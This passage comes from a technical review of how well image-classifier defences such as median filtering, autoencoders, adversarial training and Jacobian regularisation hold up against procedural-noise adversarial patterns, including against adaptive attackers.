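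The autoencoder's design does little to force it to discard noise, because the encoded picture is larger than the original. A 400 × 400 pixel colour picture has 480,000 values, while the encoder produces 32 maps of 200 × 200, or 1,280,000 values, which leaves ample room for the bands.

The autoencoder may still have removed more noise than the scores indicate. Song and colleagues did not report YOLOv5's accuracy on clean pictures that have passed through the autoencoder. If the blurring alone lowers accuracy, it could offset part of the gain from removing noise.

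### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that works against one set of patterns may fail once the attacker chooses patterns to get around it. The experiments differ greatly in this respect:

| Defence | Patterns used in the test | Did the attacker respond to the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| median filter with retraining | 1,000 random patterns of each kind | no |
| filters, JPEG, PGD training and others tested by Yan and colleagues | fixed settings for each kind of noise | no |
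| autoencoder | one Perlin setting | no |
| ensemble adversarial training, tested by Co and colleagues | 1,000 random patterns of each kind | partly, when counting the best pattern for each image |
| Jacobian regularisation | optimised universal perturbations | probably, but without procedural noise |

The input-specific test comes closest to an adaptive attack with procedural noise, because it measures what an attacker who can see the defended network's outputs could achieve. Its 79.4% evasion rate is therefore a better guide to determined attackers than the weaker results for single patterns.

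An attacker could get past the median filter just by drawing wider bands. Bayesian optimisation would find them automatically, since it needs only the outputs of the filtered network. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the autoencoder against an attacker who knows about it.

Outside procedural noise, Mummadi (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, generated universal perturbations for the defended network as well as the undefended one. The same approach would suit the PGD-trained networks in Yan and colleagues' tests. Those networks resisted a handful of fixed patterns, which is impressive, but an attacker could search thousands of noise settings for one that fools them.

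### Frequency and low-level sensitivity

The median filter's partial success suggests that fine detail causes only some of the errors. If the errors came only from detail a pixel or two wide, a filter combined with retraining should have prevented most of them. Ensemble adversarial training had similar results, reducing the effect of fine Perlin bands while broad patterns remained effective.

Strong adversarial training also makes networks favour low frequencies, as *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) found for a ResNet-50. This could make them vulnerable to broad, hard-edged stripes. Yan and colleagues' tests don't show whether it does, because their Gabor stripes were probably only about 8 pixels apart and the simplex noise they used on ImageNet had soft edges.

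The patterns hardly affected the PGD-trained networks, which are also convolutional. This is evidence that convolution alone does not cause the vulnerability. Convolution may make it easy for a repeating pattern to build up, but how much the output changes depends on what the network has learned.

Adversarially robust networks still seem to use low-level features. According to *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, their hidden neurons are mostly generalists that detect such features, with no strong preference for shape or texture. A network can therefore rely on edges and stripes without being easily fooled by faint ones. Ordinary networks are probably vulnerable because they respond too strongly to faint low-level patterns. Jacobian regularisation reduces this response, so testing it on ImageNet with Perlin noise would be a good way to check this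 explanation.
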